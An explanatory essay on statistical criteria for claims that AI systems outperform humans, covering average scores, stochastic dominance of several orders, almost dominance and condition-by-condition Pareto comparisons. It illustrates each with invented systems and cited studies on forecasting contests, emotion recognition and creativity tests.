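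The verdicts differ partly because the opponents do. The Cup is open to anyone, whereas the Pros earned their places with excellent track records. When an AI came eighth in the 2025 summer Cup, Ben Wilson of Metaculus warned that most entrants were amateurs and that the contest had only 60 questions, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Many entrants also answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that a bot in the spring 2026 Cup ranked 33rd of 1,130 humans, which puts it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Everyone who beat it was in that smaller group, so its high overall rank came from beating over a thousand people who had answered fewer questions.

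The contests also pick their winners differently. First place in the Cup goes to whoever did best on that season's questions, which can depend on luck, and several bots were competing for it. The order was still changing near the end. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) shows that on August 20 a bot was first and people were second and third. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the best AI systems are now close to top humans, but compares such results to exhibition matches.

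The team contest leaves less room for luck. *FutureEval spring results* explains how Metaculus ran the previous round, in which the Pros' lead of 1.25 points was also too small to be significant. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot selected. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts, and all 99 shared questions counted equally. Conditions still differed, since Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while bots had the last hour and a half.

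Pooling the forecasts does not explain why the Pros kept up with the bots. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots mattered much more, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by about 12 points per question.

The two results are therefore compatible. The best AI systems can beat nearly everyone in an open contest while the ten best bots, as a team, are about level with ten excellent humans. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The evidence for "equal" is good, but the evidence for "beat" comes mainly from the Cup. The ForecastBench benchmark does not add much to it. The leading AI systems score slightly higher there than elite human "superforecasters", but *The Copier Line* notes that the benchmark's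 own organizers consider this more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. It also found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market prices they had been shown.

### What a higher mean fails to support

AI researchers have the same problem when they compare models with one another. They call a model "state of the art" when it has the best average score, and readers take this to mean more. Oh (2026), in *Position*, lists three further things that readers may assume, with a simple check for each:

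- The lead is large enough to matter. Oh divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks, and treats 0.2 or less as negligible.
- The leader wins on most tasks. Its win rate should be above 60%.
- The lead does not depend on a few tasks. Oh counts how many tasks one must remove before the leader is no longer ahead, and calls the lead fragile if that is 20% of them or fewer.

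In the example where the system wins nine tasks narrowly and loses the tenth heavily, humans have the higher mean, but their lead fails all three checks. The lead is only about 0.17 standard deviations, humans win just 10% of the tasks, and removing the tenth task puts the system ahead.

Oh applied the checks to the leading models on ten public leaderboards, comparing them in pairs. On six of the leaderboards, the model with the better mean failed at least one check in over half the pairs. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, to 75% on a test of forecasting numerical series. Adding tasks did little to lower the failure rates, which on MMLU were about the same with seven subjects as with all 57. On the forecasting test, scoring the same models and data without squaring the errors lowered the share from 75% to 62%, because squaring lets one unusual dataset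 dominate the average.

These figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many pairs of top models are nearly tied, and nobody would make a strong claim for the leading one. It is also easy to fail one check out of three. Oh acknowledges that the thresholds are not the only correct ones, but still found the pattern after relaxing them.

Oh denies that a higher average justifies a broad claim of superiority. A practical objection is that most users just want the model that does best on average. Oh agrees that averages help people find good models, but someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its average over 57 subjects may get one that is weak at chemistry. Oh's position seems right, and an author can easily follow it by writing "has the highest average score on this test" and reporting the win rate next to it.

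Passing Oh's checks would not establish the stronger criteria either, because the checks can show that a lead is broad but do not test for a serious weakness. System A passes all of them easily. Its lead over humans is about 0.8 standard deviations, it wins in three of the four conditions, and one would have to remove two conditions to erase its lead. It still does worse than humans in condition 1.

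### When the average is the right criterion

For some users, that weakness hardly matters. Suppose a shop uses System A to label 100,000 product photos, each point is worth the same amount of money, and the four conditions are equally common. A's lead of 17.5 points per photo adds up to 1.75 million points, and with so many photos, luck in which conditions turn up has almost no effect on that total. The shop loses a little on a quarter of the photos and gains much more on the rest. Because all the gains and losses are its own, the average is all it needs to know.

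The average becomes misleading when one of those assumptions fails. The mix of conditions in real use may differ from the mix in the test, or the work may come in long runs of one condition, so that a user who needs A for only a month sees only condition 1. The points may also differ in value. If any score below 35 means an accident, A has an accident in a quarter of its cases and humans have none, and A's perfect scores in other cases do not make up for the accidents.

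Gains and losses may also fall on different people. Suppose A is a diagnostic system and condition 1 covers young children. Replacing doctors with A would raise the average from 65 to 82.5, but young children would get worse care, and better care for other patients would not compensate them. If the hospital knows which patients are young children, it can send them to doctors and everyone else to A. The average then rises to 85, and no group gets worse care than before.

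## First-order stochastic dominance: a better chance at every score

System A has the highest average of the four invented systems because its three perfect scores outweigh a very bad one. First-order stochastic dominance instead requires a system to be at least as likely as humans to exceed each mark, so a lead at one mark cannot offset a deficit at another.

With F_AI and F_H as the two CDFs, the AI has first-order dominance if

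F_AI(x) ≤ F_H(x) at every score x, and F_AI(x) < F_H(x) for at least one x.

### Checking dominance by sorting

When both sides have the same number of scores, one can check for dominance without drawing the curves, by sorting each side's scores and comparing them position by position. *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) illustrates this with the heights of 20 men and 20 women. Some of the women are taller than the men next to them when the groups stand in no particular order, but when each group lines up by height, every man is taller than the woman at the same position, so the men's heights dominate. For groups of different sizes, one compares quantiles, the scores at given fractions of the way up each sorted list (the median is the quantile halfway up). The AI has first-order dominance if every one of its quantiles is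 at least as high as the humans' and some are higher.

Sorting the scores of Systems B and C gives:

| Position | Humans | System B | B's lead | System C | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 | 70 | +30 | 60 | +20 |
| Second | 60 | 75 | +15 | 65 | +5 |
| Third | 70 | 80 | +10 | 75 | +5 |
| Highest | 90 | 85 | −5 | 95 | +5 |

C passes because it leads at every position. B has a larger lead than C at the first three positions but trails at the last one, so it fails.

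Another equivalent definition, given in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002), is that one option dominates another when its expected value is at least as high for everyone whose valuation never falls as the score rises. C meets this definition because its score is higher at each position in the table, so any such person values it at least as much at each position, and therefore on average. Conversely, a user who needs a score above 88 and cares about nothing else values each option by its chance of exceeding 88. There could be such a user for every possible mark, so an AI that all of them value at least as highly as humans must be at least as likely as humans to exceed every mark.

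This makes first-order dominance useful to someone who has to choose a system for many users without knowing what they need. The users can disagree about how much better a 90 is than an 80, as long as they agree that it is no worse.

For the same reason, rescaling the scores cannot change the result, as long as higher scores stay higher. Suppose a testing company changes 90 to 300 and 95 to 310, and leaves the lower scores alone. The humans' average rises from 65 to 117.5 and overtakes B's 77.5, although nobody's performance has changed. C still leads at every position. This is an advantage over the average criterion because many AI tests use scales with no natural unit. Changing the weights of individual questions can still affect the result, because it can alter who scores higher than whom.

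### Winning the sorted comparison and losing the real one

After sorting, scores are no longer matched by condition. For example, C's 60 from condition 4 is compared with the humans' 40 from condition 1. This is how C can dominate humans while trailing them in conditions 3 and 4.

In a more extreme case, humans score 60, 70, 80 and 90 in four conditions, and a system scores 95, 65, 75 and 85 in the same four. When each set of scores is sorted, the system is ahead by 5 points at every position, but it wins only the first condition and loses the other three. First-order dominance therefore does not show that a system is better in every condition.

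A system with first-order dominance can still lose a particular contest. If C and a human each face a condition drawn separately at random, there are 16 equally likely combinations, of which C wins ten, ties one and loses five. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that whenever the draws are independent, the dominated side comes out ahead at most half the time.

Sometimes human and AI scores have no natural pairing. For example, a group of people and a set of runs of one model have no particular order. Someone who will get a random person or a random run needs only the two score distributions to compare the two options.

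### Why the best human matters so much

First-order dominance is also very sensitive to the best human. Take a system that always scores a, and compare it with a population of people. It has first-order dominance only if a is at least the best human's score. The proof takes two lines:

- If someone scores above a, humans sometimes exceed a and the system never does, so dominance fails at the mark a.
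- If nobody scores above a, the system exceeds every mark below a and humans exceed no mark from a upward, so dominance holds (unless everyone scores exactly a).

A system that scored 99 every time would therefore fail if one person in a million scored 100. The result also depends on how many people the testers recruit, because testing more people can raise the best human score but never lower it.

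Many leaderboards list human performance as a single number. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, point out that a variable result cannot dominate a fixed benchmark if the result has any chance of falling below the benchmark. For example, an AI that usually scores 95 but occasionally scores 70 does not dominate a listed "human score" of 71.

Differences in spread can also prevent dominance. If two sets of scores follow bell curves with different spreads, neither can dominate the other, however far apart their averages are, because the wider curve gives a better chance of both extremely high and extremely low scores. Real test scores have a minimum and a maximum, so this result doesn't apply to them exactly. But one model's scores often vary much less between runs than people's scores vary from person to person, and a consistent model with a high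 average is most likely to fall short at the very highest scores.

### GPT-4o and 17,680 people

The emotion-recognition study by Akben and colleagues fits this pattern. Each of its 36 photographs comes with four possible descriptions of the person's state of mind. GPT-4o's runs averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, while people's scores averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

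In half of its runs, the model first saw ten photographs from the dataset with the correct answers. The paper counted all 36 photographs in every run, so some of the runs with examples may have included questions whose answers the model had just seen. This probably did not matter much, since the average score was 0.91 with the examples and 0.89 without.

The paper reports quantiles from the 3rd to the 97th percentile, and separately the lowest and highest scores. Together they look like this:

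| | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 3rd percentile | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 10th percentile | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Median | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 90th percentile | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 97th percentile | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Highest score | 0.97 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o leads at every reported percentile, by a margin that shrinks from about 0.4 to about 0.03, but the best human scores higher than the best GPT-4o run. The paper left out the extreme percentiles because the limits of the scale constrain scores there. This is sensible when estimating percentiles, but a few excellent people could disprove a claim of dominance at the top of the scale.

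These figures also contain a mistake, since a model whose lowest score is 0.84 cannot have a 3rd percentile of 0.77 or a 10th percentile of 0.80. Whichever figures are right, the model's weakest runs scored far above the weakest people, so the mistake does not affect the comparison of the lowest scores. But it makes small differences elsewhere harder to trust.

Akben and colleagues also ran a formal test of first-order dominance. Its null hypothesis, which the test assumes is true unless the data give strong enough evidence against it, was that GPT-4o dominates humans. The p-value was 0.89 in the text and 0.995 in a note under a figure, both far above the usual 0.05 cutoff for rejecting a null hypothesis. They concluded that GPT-4o dominates, but failing to reject a null hypothesis does not prove it.

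Strict dominance fails in the sample, since only humans got a perfect score. But GPT-4o might still be able to get one. If it had a 1% chance of a perfect score on each run, it would have a 37% chance of getting none in 100 runs. So we can't tell from the data whether GPT-4o is as likely as a random person to get a perfect score.

A random run of GPT-4o is a better choice than a random person for this test, unless only a perfect score will do. But the paper makes the stronger claim that the model's accuracy "surpasses that of any individual", which its own table contradicts.

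A second test, with 37 newer photographs of a more diverse group of people, gave similar results. GPT-4o averaged 0.83 and humans 0.62, but the best person scored 0.97, above GPT-4o's best run of 0.92. The authors think GPT-4o may have seen the older test in training but is unlikely to have seen the newer one, which makes the newer test better evidence of real ability.

When groups vote, humans score higher on the newer test too, with an estimated 96.0% compared with 92.4% for groups of GPT-4o runs. An organization that could ask several people for each answer would learn little from the model's lead over people working alone.

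### Almost stochastic dominance

Strict dominance is rare even between AI models. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart's *Deep Dominance* (2019) re-examined 510 comparisons of language-processing models and found strict dominance in five (0.98%). *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) applied strict dominance to a set of classifiers (programs that assign data to categories) and could rank only two pairs.

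Some of these failures seem absurd. Leshno and Levy describe a gamble that pays a million dollars with 99% probability and nothing otherwise. It does not dominate a guaranteed dollar, because it has a 1% chance of paying less. They doubt that anybody would take the dollar, and propose almost stochastic dominance, which permits a violation smaller than a stated limit.

To measure the violation, add up the gaps at the positions where humans lead, and divide by the total of all the gaps. For System B,

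violation ratio = 5 / (30 + 15 + 10 + 5) = 5/60 ≈ 8.3%.

This is the same as finding what fraction of the area between the two CDFs favors humans. A ratio of 0 means no gap favors humans. B almost dominates humans at a tolerance of 10% but not at 5%.

Leshno and Levy also proved that if the violation ratio is ε, the system has at least as high an expected value for every user whose most valuable point is worth no more than 1/ε − 1 times their least valuable one. For B that limit is 11, so B's weakness between 85 and 90 can outweigh its leads elsewhere only for a user who values each point in that range more than eleven times as highly as the points lower down. Someone who needs a score of 88 is in that position, but most users probably are not.

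Dror and colleagues use a version of the ratio that squares each gap before adding. B's violation is then 25 / (900 + 225 + 100 + 25), or 2%. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, and B's large gaps are all in its favor. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to models scored on several metrics at once.

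A serious drawback of the squared version is that, with a generous tolerance, it can favor a system whose average is lower than the humans'. Dror and colleagues declare a model better when a statistical bound on its squared violation ratio is below 50%, which let them pick a winner in all 510 comparisons. Suppose humans score 40, 60, 70 and 80, and a system scores 50, 56, 66 and 76. The system is 10 points ahead at the lowest position and 4 behind at the other three, so it averages 62 against the humans' 62.5. Its squared violation ratio is still only 48/148, or 32%, well below 50%. Without squaring, the ratio is 12/22, or 55%.

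Squaring can also produce inconsistent rankings. Müller and Wiesel show that, with a fixed tolerance, option A may almost dominate B, and B may almost dominate C, without A almost dominating C. The unsquared ratio never has this problem, so it seems preferable for claims about AI and humans. A report that uses the squared version should say so, because the two versions give 8.3% and 2% for the same scores.

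### Who should set the tolerance

Leshno and Levy allow any tolerance below 50%. For the unsquared ratio, a violation below 50% means only that the system's total leads exceed its total deficits, which is the same as having a higher average. "Almost dominates" with a tolerance of 49% therefore requires little more than a higher average. Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost*, recommend that users fix a much smaller limit in advance, such as 5%.

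Mathematics alone cannot determine how large a violation is acceptable. Leshno and Levy call the limit subjective and suggest finding it with an experiment in which people choose between two gambles. The experimenter raises the best payoff of one gamble until 95% of people choose it, then calculates the violation ratio at that point. Guo and colleagues describe asking each member of a group how large a violation they would accept, then checking whether the actual violation is smaller than every answer.

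Asking each member suits AI systems because the party making the claim often isn't the one who suffers from a bad result. A developer who sees a violation of 8.3% before picking the tolerance can choose 10%. The people who will depend on the system should set the tolerance beforehand, by deciding how many times more one point could matter than another. If the answer is k, the tolerance should be 1/(1 + k). A hospital that considers some points 100 times as important as others should accept a violation of up to about 1%.

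They also need to fix the scale, because rescaling the scores can change the degree of almost dominance, though it cannot affect strict dominance. If 90 counts as 300, B's deficit at the top grows from 5 points to 215 and its violation ratio from 8.3% to 80%. Del Barrio and colleagues offer a measure that rescaling cannot affect, the share of positions at which the order is wrong. For B it is one in four, or 25%. However, this measure gives a deficit of one point the same weight as a deficit of fifty.

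That measure goes back to Francis Galton, who used it in 1876 to answer a question from Charles Darwin about two samples of 15. The order was reversed at only two positions, which Galton took as good evidence of a real difference. The evidence was weaker than he thought, because two or fewer reversals would occur with probability 3/16, or about 19%, even if there were no difference. Results from an AI test with 15 tasks call for the same caution.

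It is hard to find one tolerance that ranks many models consistently. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) avoids choosing a tolerance by comparing each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranking the lowest first. This works for a leaderboard but is less helpful for a claim about humans, because the system that comes closest to dominating may still not come close enough to support the claim.

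Even a well-chosen tolerance leaves out where the violation occurs. System A, with its dangerous score of 30, does not look much worse than B on any of these measures:

| | Leads in sorted order | Violation ratio | With squared gaps | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −10, +40, +30, +10 | 11.1% | 3.7% | 25% |
| System B | +30, +15, +10, −5 | 8.3% | 2.0% | 25% |

A and B would both pass a tolerance of 5% on the squared ratio. Yet B's only fault is that it never does outstandingly well, while A is worse than humans at the lowest scores. A's ratio of 11.1% implies a limit on how much more some points can be worth than others, which is a factor of eight. If a score below 35 means an accident, the points between 30 and 40 far exceed that limit. A report of almost dominance should therefore state the scores at which humans are still ahead.

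## Second-order stochastic dominance: better for anyone averse to risk

Systems A and B score about the same on measures of almost dominance, but second-order stochastic dominance separates them because it lets a system offset a deficit only with leads at lower scores. B's leads at lower scores easily offset the 5 points it loses at the top. A is behind at its lowest score, so it has no earlier lead to offset that deficit.

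The criterion takes the lowest fraction p of each side's scores and compares their averages, for every p. When both sides have the same number of equally likely scores, it is enough to compare running totals of each side's scores, added from the lowest up. *Rank-size analysis of optimal portfolio weights with a reverse-engineering application* (2026) uses the same totals to compare investments.

| Scores added | Humans | System A | System B |
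|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Lowest two | 100 | 130 | 145 |
| Lowest three | 170 | 230 | 225 |
| All four | 260 | 330 | 310 |

B is ahead of the humans at every step, so it passes. A has the highest total, and therefore the highest mean, but it fails at the first step, where it has 30 and the humans have 40.

### Shortfalls and risk aversion

The criterion also has a definition in terms of CDFs. Let S(x) be the area under a CDF up to the score x:

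S(x) = ∫ F(t) dt, from the bottom of the scale to x.

The AI has second-order dominance if S_AI(x) ≤ S_H(x) at every x, with a strict inequality for at least one x. *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, by Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, notes that the area S(x) is the average shortfall below a target of x, counting scores that reach the target as a shortfall of zero. B never reaches a target of 88, but it misses by 10.5 points on average, while humans miss by 23.5. With a target of 40, humans never fall short, but A falls short by 2.5 points on average.

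The two definitions agree because of a formula that Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove:

p × (average of the worst p) = the largest value of p·x − S(x) over all targets x.

For the humans' worst half, the left side is 0.5 × 50 = 25. The right side is largest at x = 60, where it is also 30 − 5 = 25. If a system's shortfall is no larger than the humans' at any target, the formula implies that its average over any worst fraction of results is at least as high as theirs. A matching formula gives the converse.

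*PySDTest* (2023), which describes a software package for dominance tests, lists a third equivalent definition: the system is at least as good as humans for everyone whose utility is increasing and concave. Utility is the value a user puts on a score. It is increasing if a higher score is never worse, and concave if each extra point is worth no more than the one before. Someone with such a utility is averse to risk and would never prefer an even chance of scoring 40 or 90 to a guaranteed 65.

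A user who values every point up to 88 equally and gains nothing from points above it wants the smallest average shortfall below 88, and so prefers B to the humans. There is such a user for every target, and any increasing concave utility is a weighted mix of these users' utilities, which is why this definition matches the others. It leaves out a user who needs at least 88 and has no use for an 87, because that user's utility is not concave.

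A simpler rule that rewards a high mean and penalizes a large standard deviation can rank a system below humans even when the system never does worse. Suppose humans always score 40, and a system scores 40 three times out of four and 100 otherwise. The system's mean minus its standard deviation is 29, against the humans' 40. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński showed that penalizing the average shortfall below a system's own mean avoids this problem. That penalty is 11.25 here, which leaves the system with 43.75.

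### The advantage of being consistent

Suppose a system always scores a, and humans' scores vary around a mean of m. The system has second-order dominance exactly when a is at least m:

- If a is at least m, the system's worst p of scores still average a. The humans' worst p average at most m, because the lowest part of a list cannot average more than the whole, and for small p they average less. The system therefore passes.
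- If a is below m, the system fails when p covers all the scores.

Against the humans in the table, the required score is therefore 65, compared with 90 for first-order dominance.

A consistent system can have second-order dominance over a group of people even if most of them beat it. If one person scores 10 and three score 80, their mean is 62.5. A system that always scores 63 has second-order dominance over them, although three of the four beat it. A real test of word association gives a less extreme example. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a dataset in which 26,585 people each named ten words as different as possible. Their mean score was 80.86, with a standard deviation of 6.58. A model that always scored 81 would have second-order dominance over them, but nearly half of them would beat it if their scores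 followed a bell curve.

The first half of the proof also applies to a system whose scores vary, provided its lowest score is at least the human mean. GPT-4o meets this condition on Akben and colleagues' emotion test, where even its weakest runs scored above the human mean.

Guan, Huang and Wang note in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) that one bell curve dominates another if its mean is at least as high and its spread is no wider. A model that is better on average and steadier than people will therefore tend to pass. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) reports scores that fit this description from a task in which people and AI models thought of unusual uses for objects. The AI answers averaged 0.51 for originality, with a range of 0.12, and the human answers averaged 0.44, with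 a range of 0.36. However, AI programs scored the answers, and such programs can favor AI-written ones.

Consistency needs checking, because some comparisons find that AI systems' scores vary more than people's. In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity* (2025), AI models averaged 0.037 points more than people, but their total scores also varied more. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the models' wider spread would rule out second-order dominance. Each model counted as one contestant, so the variation was between models. Repeated runs of a single model might have varied much less.

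Comparing one model's runs with a population of people can misrepresent risk. Much of the human spread consists of differences between people, which are a risk only to someone who gets a person at random. A patient who can choose a doctor with a good record avoids much of that risk. A model's steady score can also hide a fixed weakness. If the model misses the same tenth of diagnoses on every run, its score barely varies, but a patient with one of those diseases gets the wrong answer every time. A claim about safety should therefore compare the distributions of human and model results on individual cases.

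If the human benchmark is a single score, a system whose scores vary can second-order dominate it only if the system's lowest score is at least that high, the same condition as for first-order dominance. System D second-order dominates the humans' four scores but not their average of 65, because its lowest score is 45.

When humans and the system have faced the same conditions, a result from Guan and colleagues provides a check. The check is to order the conditions by the system's score, lowest first, and keep a running total of its leads over humans. If the total never falls below zero, the system's scores are at least as good as humans' for every risk-averse user. B's running totals are 30, 35, 55 and 50, so it passes. C has second-order dominance but fails the check, because it trails humans by 30 points in its worst condition. Passing gives some reassurance that humans would not have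 done much better where the system scores lowest.

### Why the scale matters

Rescaling scores without changing their order cannot affect first-order dominance, but it can change whether second-order dominance holds. If a 90 counts as 300 and lower scores stay the same, the humans' total rises from 260 to 470. B's total is still 310, so B now fails at the last step.

This change is larger than necessary, since B fails as soon as a 90 counts as more than 140. Each of the five points between 85 and 90 is then worth more than eleven ordinary points, the same factor that B's violation ratio implied. Compressing the top of the scale cannot turn a pass into a fail, because a concave change of scale only makes the user more cautious. A fails on any scale that keeps 30 below 40.

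The problem is worst for ordinal ratings, which rank results without measuring the distances between them. Suppose judges rate all of an AI's reports "good", and rate half of the humans' reports "fair" and half "excellent". If these ratings count as 3, 2 and 4, then adding from the worst rating up gives sums of 3 and 6 for the AI and 2 and 6 for the humans, so the AI has second-order dominance. But if "excellent" counts as 5, which fits the judges' ratings equally well, the humans' total is 7 and the AI no longer has dominance.

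*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) found a similar weakness in surveys that ask people whether they are very, pretty or not too happy. The estimated CDFs of two groups' happiness almost always cross in large samples, so some order-preserving change of scale changes which group is happier on average. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and in each one rejected the conditions for a ranking that does not depend on the scale.

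Such a reversal may need an implausible scale, so its possibility is not a reason to ignore ratings. But anyone who uses ratings to claim second-order dominance should justify the scale, for example by asking users how much more an excellent report is worth to them than a good one. Without such evidence, first-order dominance is the safer criterion because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

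### A risk-aware ranking of language models

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues used second-order dominance to rank twelve language models. The models are long obsolete, but the method applies equally well to newer ones.

The researchers scored the models' responses to 5,000 instructions on eight automatic metrics. Because the metrics had different units, they converted each score to its position, from 0 to 1, among all the models' scores on that metric. They combined each response's eight positions into one number with a geometric mean. To rank the models, they summed each model's numbers from the lowest upward and used these sums to measure how close it came to second-order dominance over the others. Converting scores to positions makes the scale depend on which models are included, so adding a weak model could change how two others compare.

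The researchers compared this ranking with one based on mean win rate, which many leaderboards used. One version is the share of rival models with a lower average. When each model has a single combined score, this gives the same order as ranking by means. Another is how often a model's response is at least as good as the best rival response. Neither version gives extra weight to a model's worst responses.

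Open Assistant came first by both mean win rate and second-order dominance, and the same four models filled the top four places in both rankings. The largest disagreement was over Flan-T5, which fell from sixth by mean win rate to twelfth by second-order dominance because its worst responses were very poor. First-order dominance already ranked it eleventh, so most of the fall came from comparing whole distributions, and only one place came from the switch to second-order dominance. A second-order ranking based on ChatGPT's judgments also put Flan-T5 near the bottom, in eleventh place. In a separate test of five models for toxic language, the first-order and second-order rankings mostly agreed.

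*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that such averages measure the size of a tail but not its shape. Two models can have the same average over their worst 1% of responses, one because those responses are all fairly bad and the other because a few are catastrophic. Averaging over a smaller fraction would reveal the difference, but only if a catastrophic response occurred during the test.

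### When high scores matter more

Some users gain mostly from very good results and lose little from bad ones. For them, the scores should be added from the top:

| Scores added | Humans | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Highest two | 160 | 200 | 165 |
| Highest three | 220 | 300 | 240 |
| All four | 260 | 330 | 310 |

Now A passes and B fails, because B's highest score is 85 and the humans' is 90. Mathematicians call this criterion the increasing convex order. It holds when the system is at least as good as the humans for every user whose utility increases with the score and is convex, meaning each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. *Clustering based on Stochastic Dominance* (2026) accordingly treats risk averters and risk seekers separately.

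Consistency does not help a system pass this test, because a system that always gets the same score must still match the best human, just as it must for first-order dominance. Passing from both ends does not guarantee first-order dominance either. A system that scores 50, 58, 75 and 95 is ahead of the humans whether scores are added from the lowest up or from the highest down, but it reaches 60 only half the time, while humans reach it three times out of four.

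The direction of the comparison also needs care when lower numbers are better, as with errors or crashes. *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport* (2025) notes that the increasing convex order is the usual choice for someone who prefers small values. A cautious user would add up the errors from largest to smallest and want the system's running total to be no higher than the humans' at every step.

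Which version to use depends largely on whether the user can discard bad results. A company looking for a new product can generate many ideas and develop only the best. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich argue in *The Best Idea* that most organizations seeking innovation would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 good ones. Suppose an idea is equally likely to have any of its source's scores in the table. With up to four independent ideas from each source, B's best idea is better on average than the humans' best. With five or more, the humans' best is better on average, because each additional idea makes them more likely to produce a 90.

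Creativity tests suggest that this difference matters in practice. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people on the ten-word test. Several models beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any model. A model whose scores hardly varied could therefore pass a comparison that starts from the lowest scores but fail one that starts from the highest. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) also found that models usually beat average humans on such tests, but that the best humans still do better in large samples.

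Generating more answers may help a model less than its scores suggest, because the answers can repeat. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. A company that asked such a model for a hundred ideas might get far fewer distinct ones.

High scores also matter when assessing misuse, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. Adding from the bottom suits uses where every result affects someone, such as medical treatment or driving. It also suits cases where users cannot tell good results from bad ones, because generating more results doesn't help them. An engineering firm might reasonably want both, adding from the top to choose an AI that proposes bridge designs and from the bottom to choose one that checks them for safety.

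## Partial orders: better in every condition, or not comparable

Both kinds of stochastic dominance pool a system's scores, so a high score in one condition can stand in for a low score in another. Condition-by-condition dominance keeps each score with its condition. If the system scores a₁ in condition 1 and humans score h₁, and so on, the system dominates when

aᵢ ≥ hᵢ in every condition i, and aᵢ > hᵢ in at least one.

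Economists know this relation as Pareto dominance. To check it for the four invented systems, subtract the humans' scores from theirs:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −10 | +40 | +30 | +10 | Incomparable |
| System B | +30 | +20 | +5 | −5 | Incomparable |
| System C | +55 | +15 | −5 | −30 | Incomparable |
| System D | +5 | +5 | +5 | +2 | Dominates humans |

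Only D passes. One minus sign is enough to fail, however large the leads in other conditions.

The criterion needs neither weights nor a common scale. Condition 1 could use exam marks and condition 2 could use hours saved, because the criterion never compares the two. First-order dominance needs a common scale because it sorts the scores from all conditions together.

However, the criterion gives only a partial order. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, define a partial order by three properties. For lists of scores, the first is that every list is at least as good as itself. The second is that two different lists cannot each be at least as good as the other. The third is that if D is at least as good as humans and a system E is at least as good as D, then E is at least as good as humans.

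### Incomparable does not mean equal

It is tempting to report an incomparable result as a draw, but incomparability behaves differently from a tie.

If B had tied with humans in every condition, one extra point in any condition would put it ahead. But B scores 85 in condition 4, where humans score 90, so it could gain a point in all four conditions and still be incomparable with humans.

Ties are also transitive, so if B tied with both humans and D, then D would tie with humans. The same doesn't hold for incomparability, since B is incomparable with both humans and D, yet D dominates humans. B and D are incomparable because B beats D in condition 1 and trails it in condition 4.

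"Incomparable" is therefore a finding about the system, and it is useful if the report names the conditions in which each side is ahead. Users can then divide the work, as the hospital did when it kept doctors for young children and used A for everyone else. That combination dominates both humans alone and A alone. If A had tied with humans, dividing the work would not have improved the results.

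### How finely to divide the conditions

The verdict depends on who draws the boundaries between conditions. With equal weights, each of the three failing systems passes if a tester merges the right ones:

- A passes if conditions 1 and 2 become a single condition, in which it averages 65 and humans average 50.
- B passes if conditions 3 and 4 become one, because both sides then average 80 there and B leads in the other two.
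- C passes if the tester pairs condition 1 with 4 and condition 2 with 3. It then leads by 77.5 to 65 and by 70 to 65.

Merging all four conditions leaves only the average criterion. Splitting conditions can leave fewer systems comparable with humans. D averages 45 in condition 1, but it might score 65 on half of that work and 25 on the other half, while humans score 40 on both. Dividing condition 1 in two would then make D incomparable with humans.

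Dividing a comparison into more conditions also makes it more likely that chance will change the result in at least one of them. Suppose a system and humans are equally good, so that who comes out ahead in each of ten conditions is a coin flip. The chance that the system wins all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Even a system that is better in every condition, and has a 90% chance of winning each, would win all ten only about 35% of the time. Tests across conditions have to allow for this.

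The criterion becomes useless if there is no limit on the conditions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that if the class of possible environments is broad enough, no policy (a rule for choosing actions) dominates any other. In the proof, every policy has "buddy environments" that reward it and punish the alternatives. So no AI could dominate humans across all such environments, nor could a human dominate a program that acts at random.

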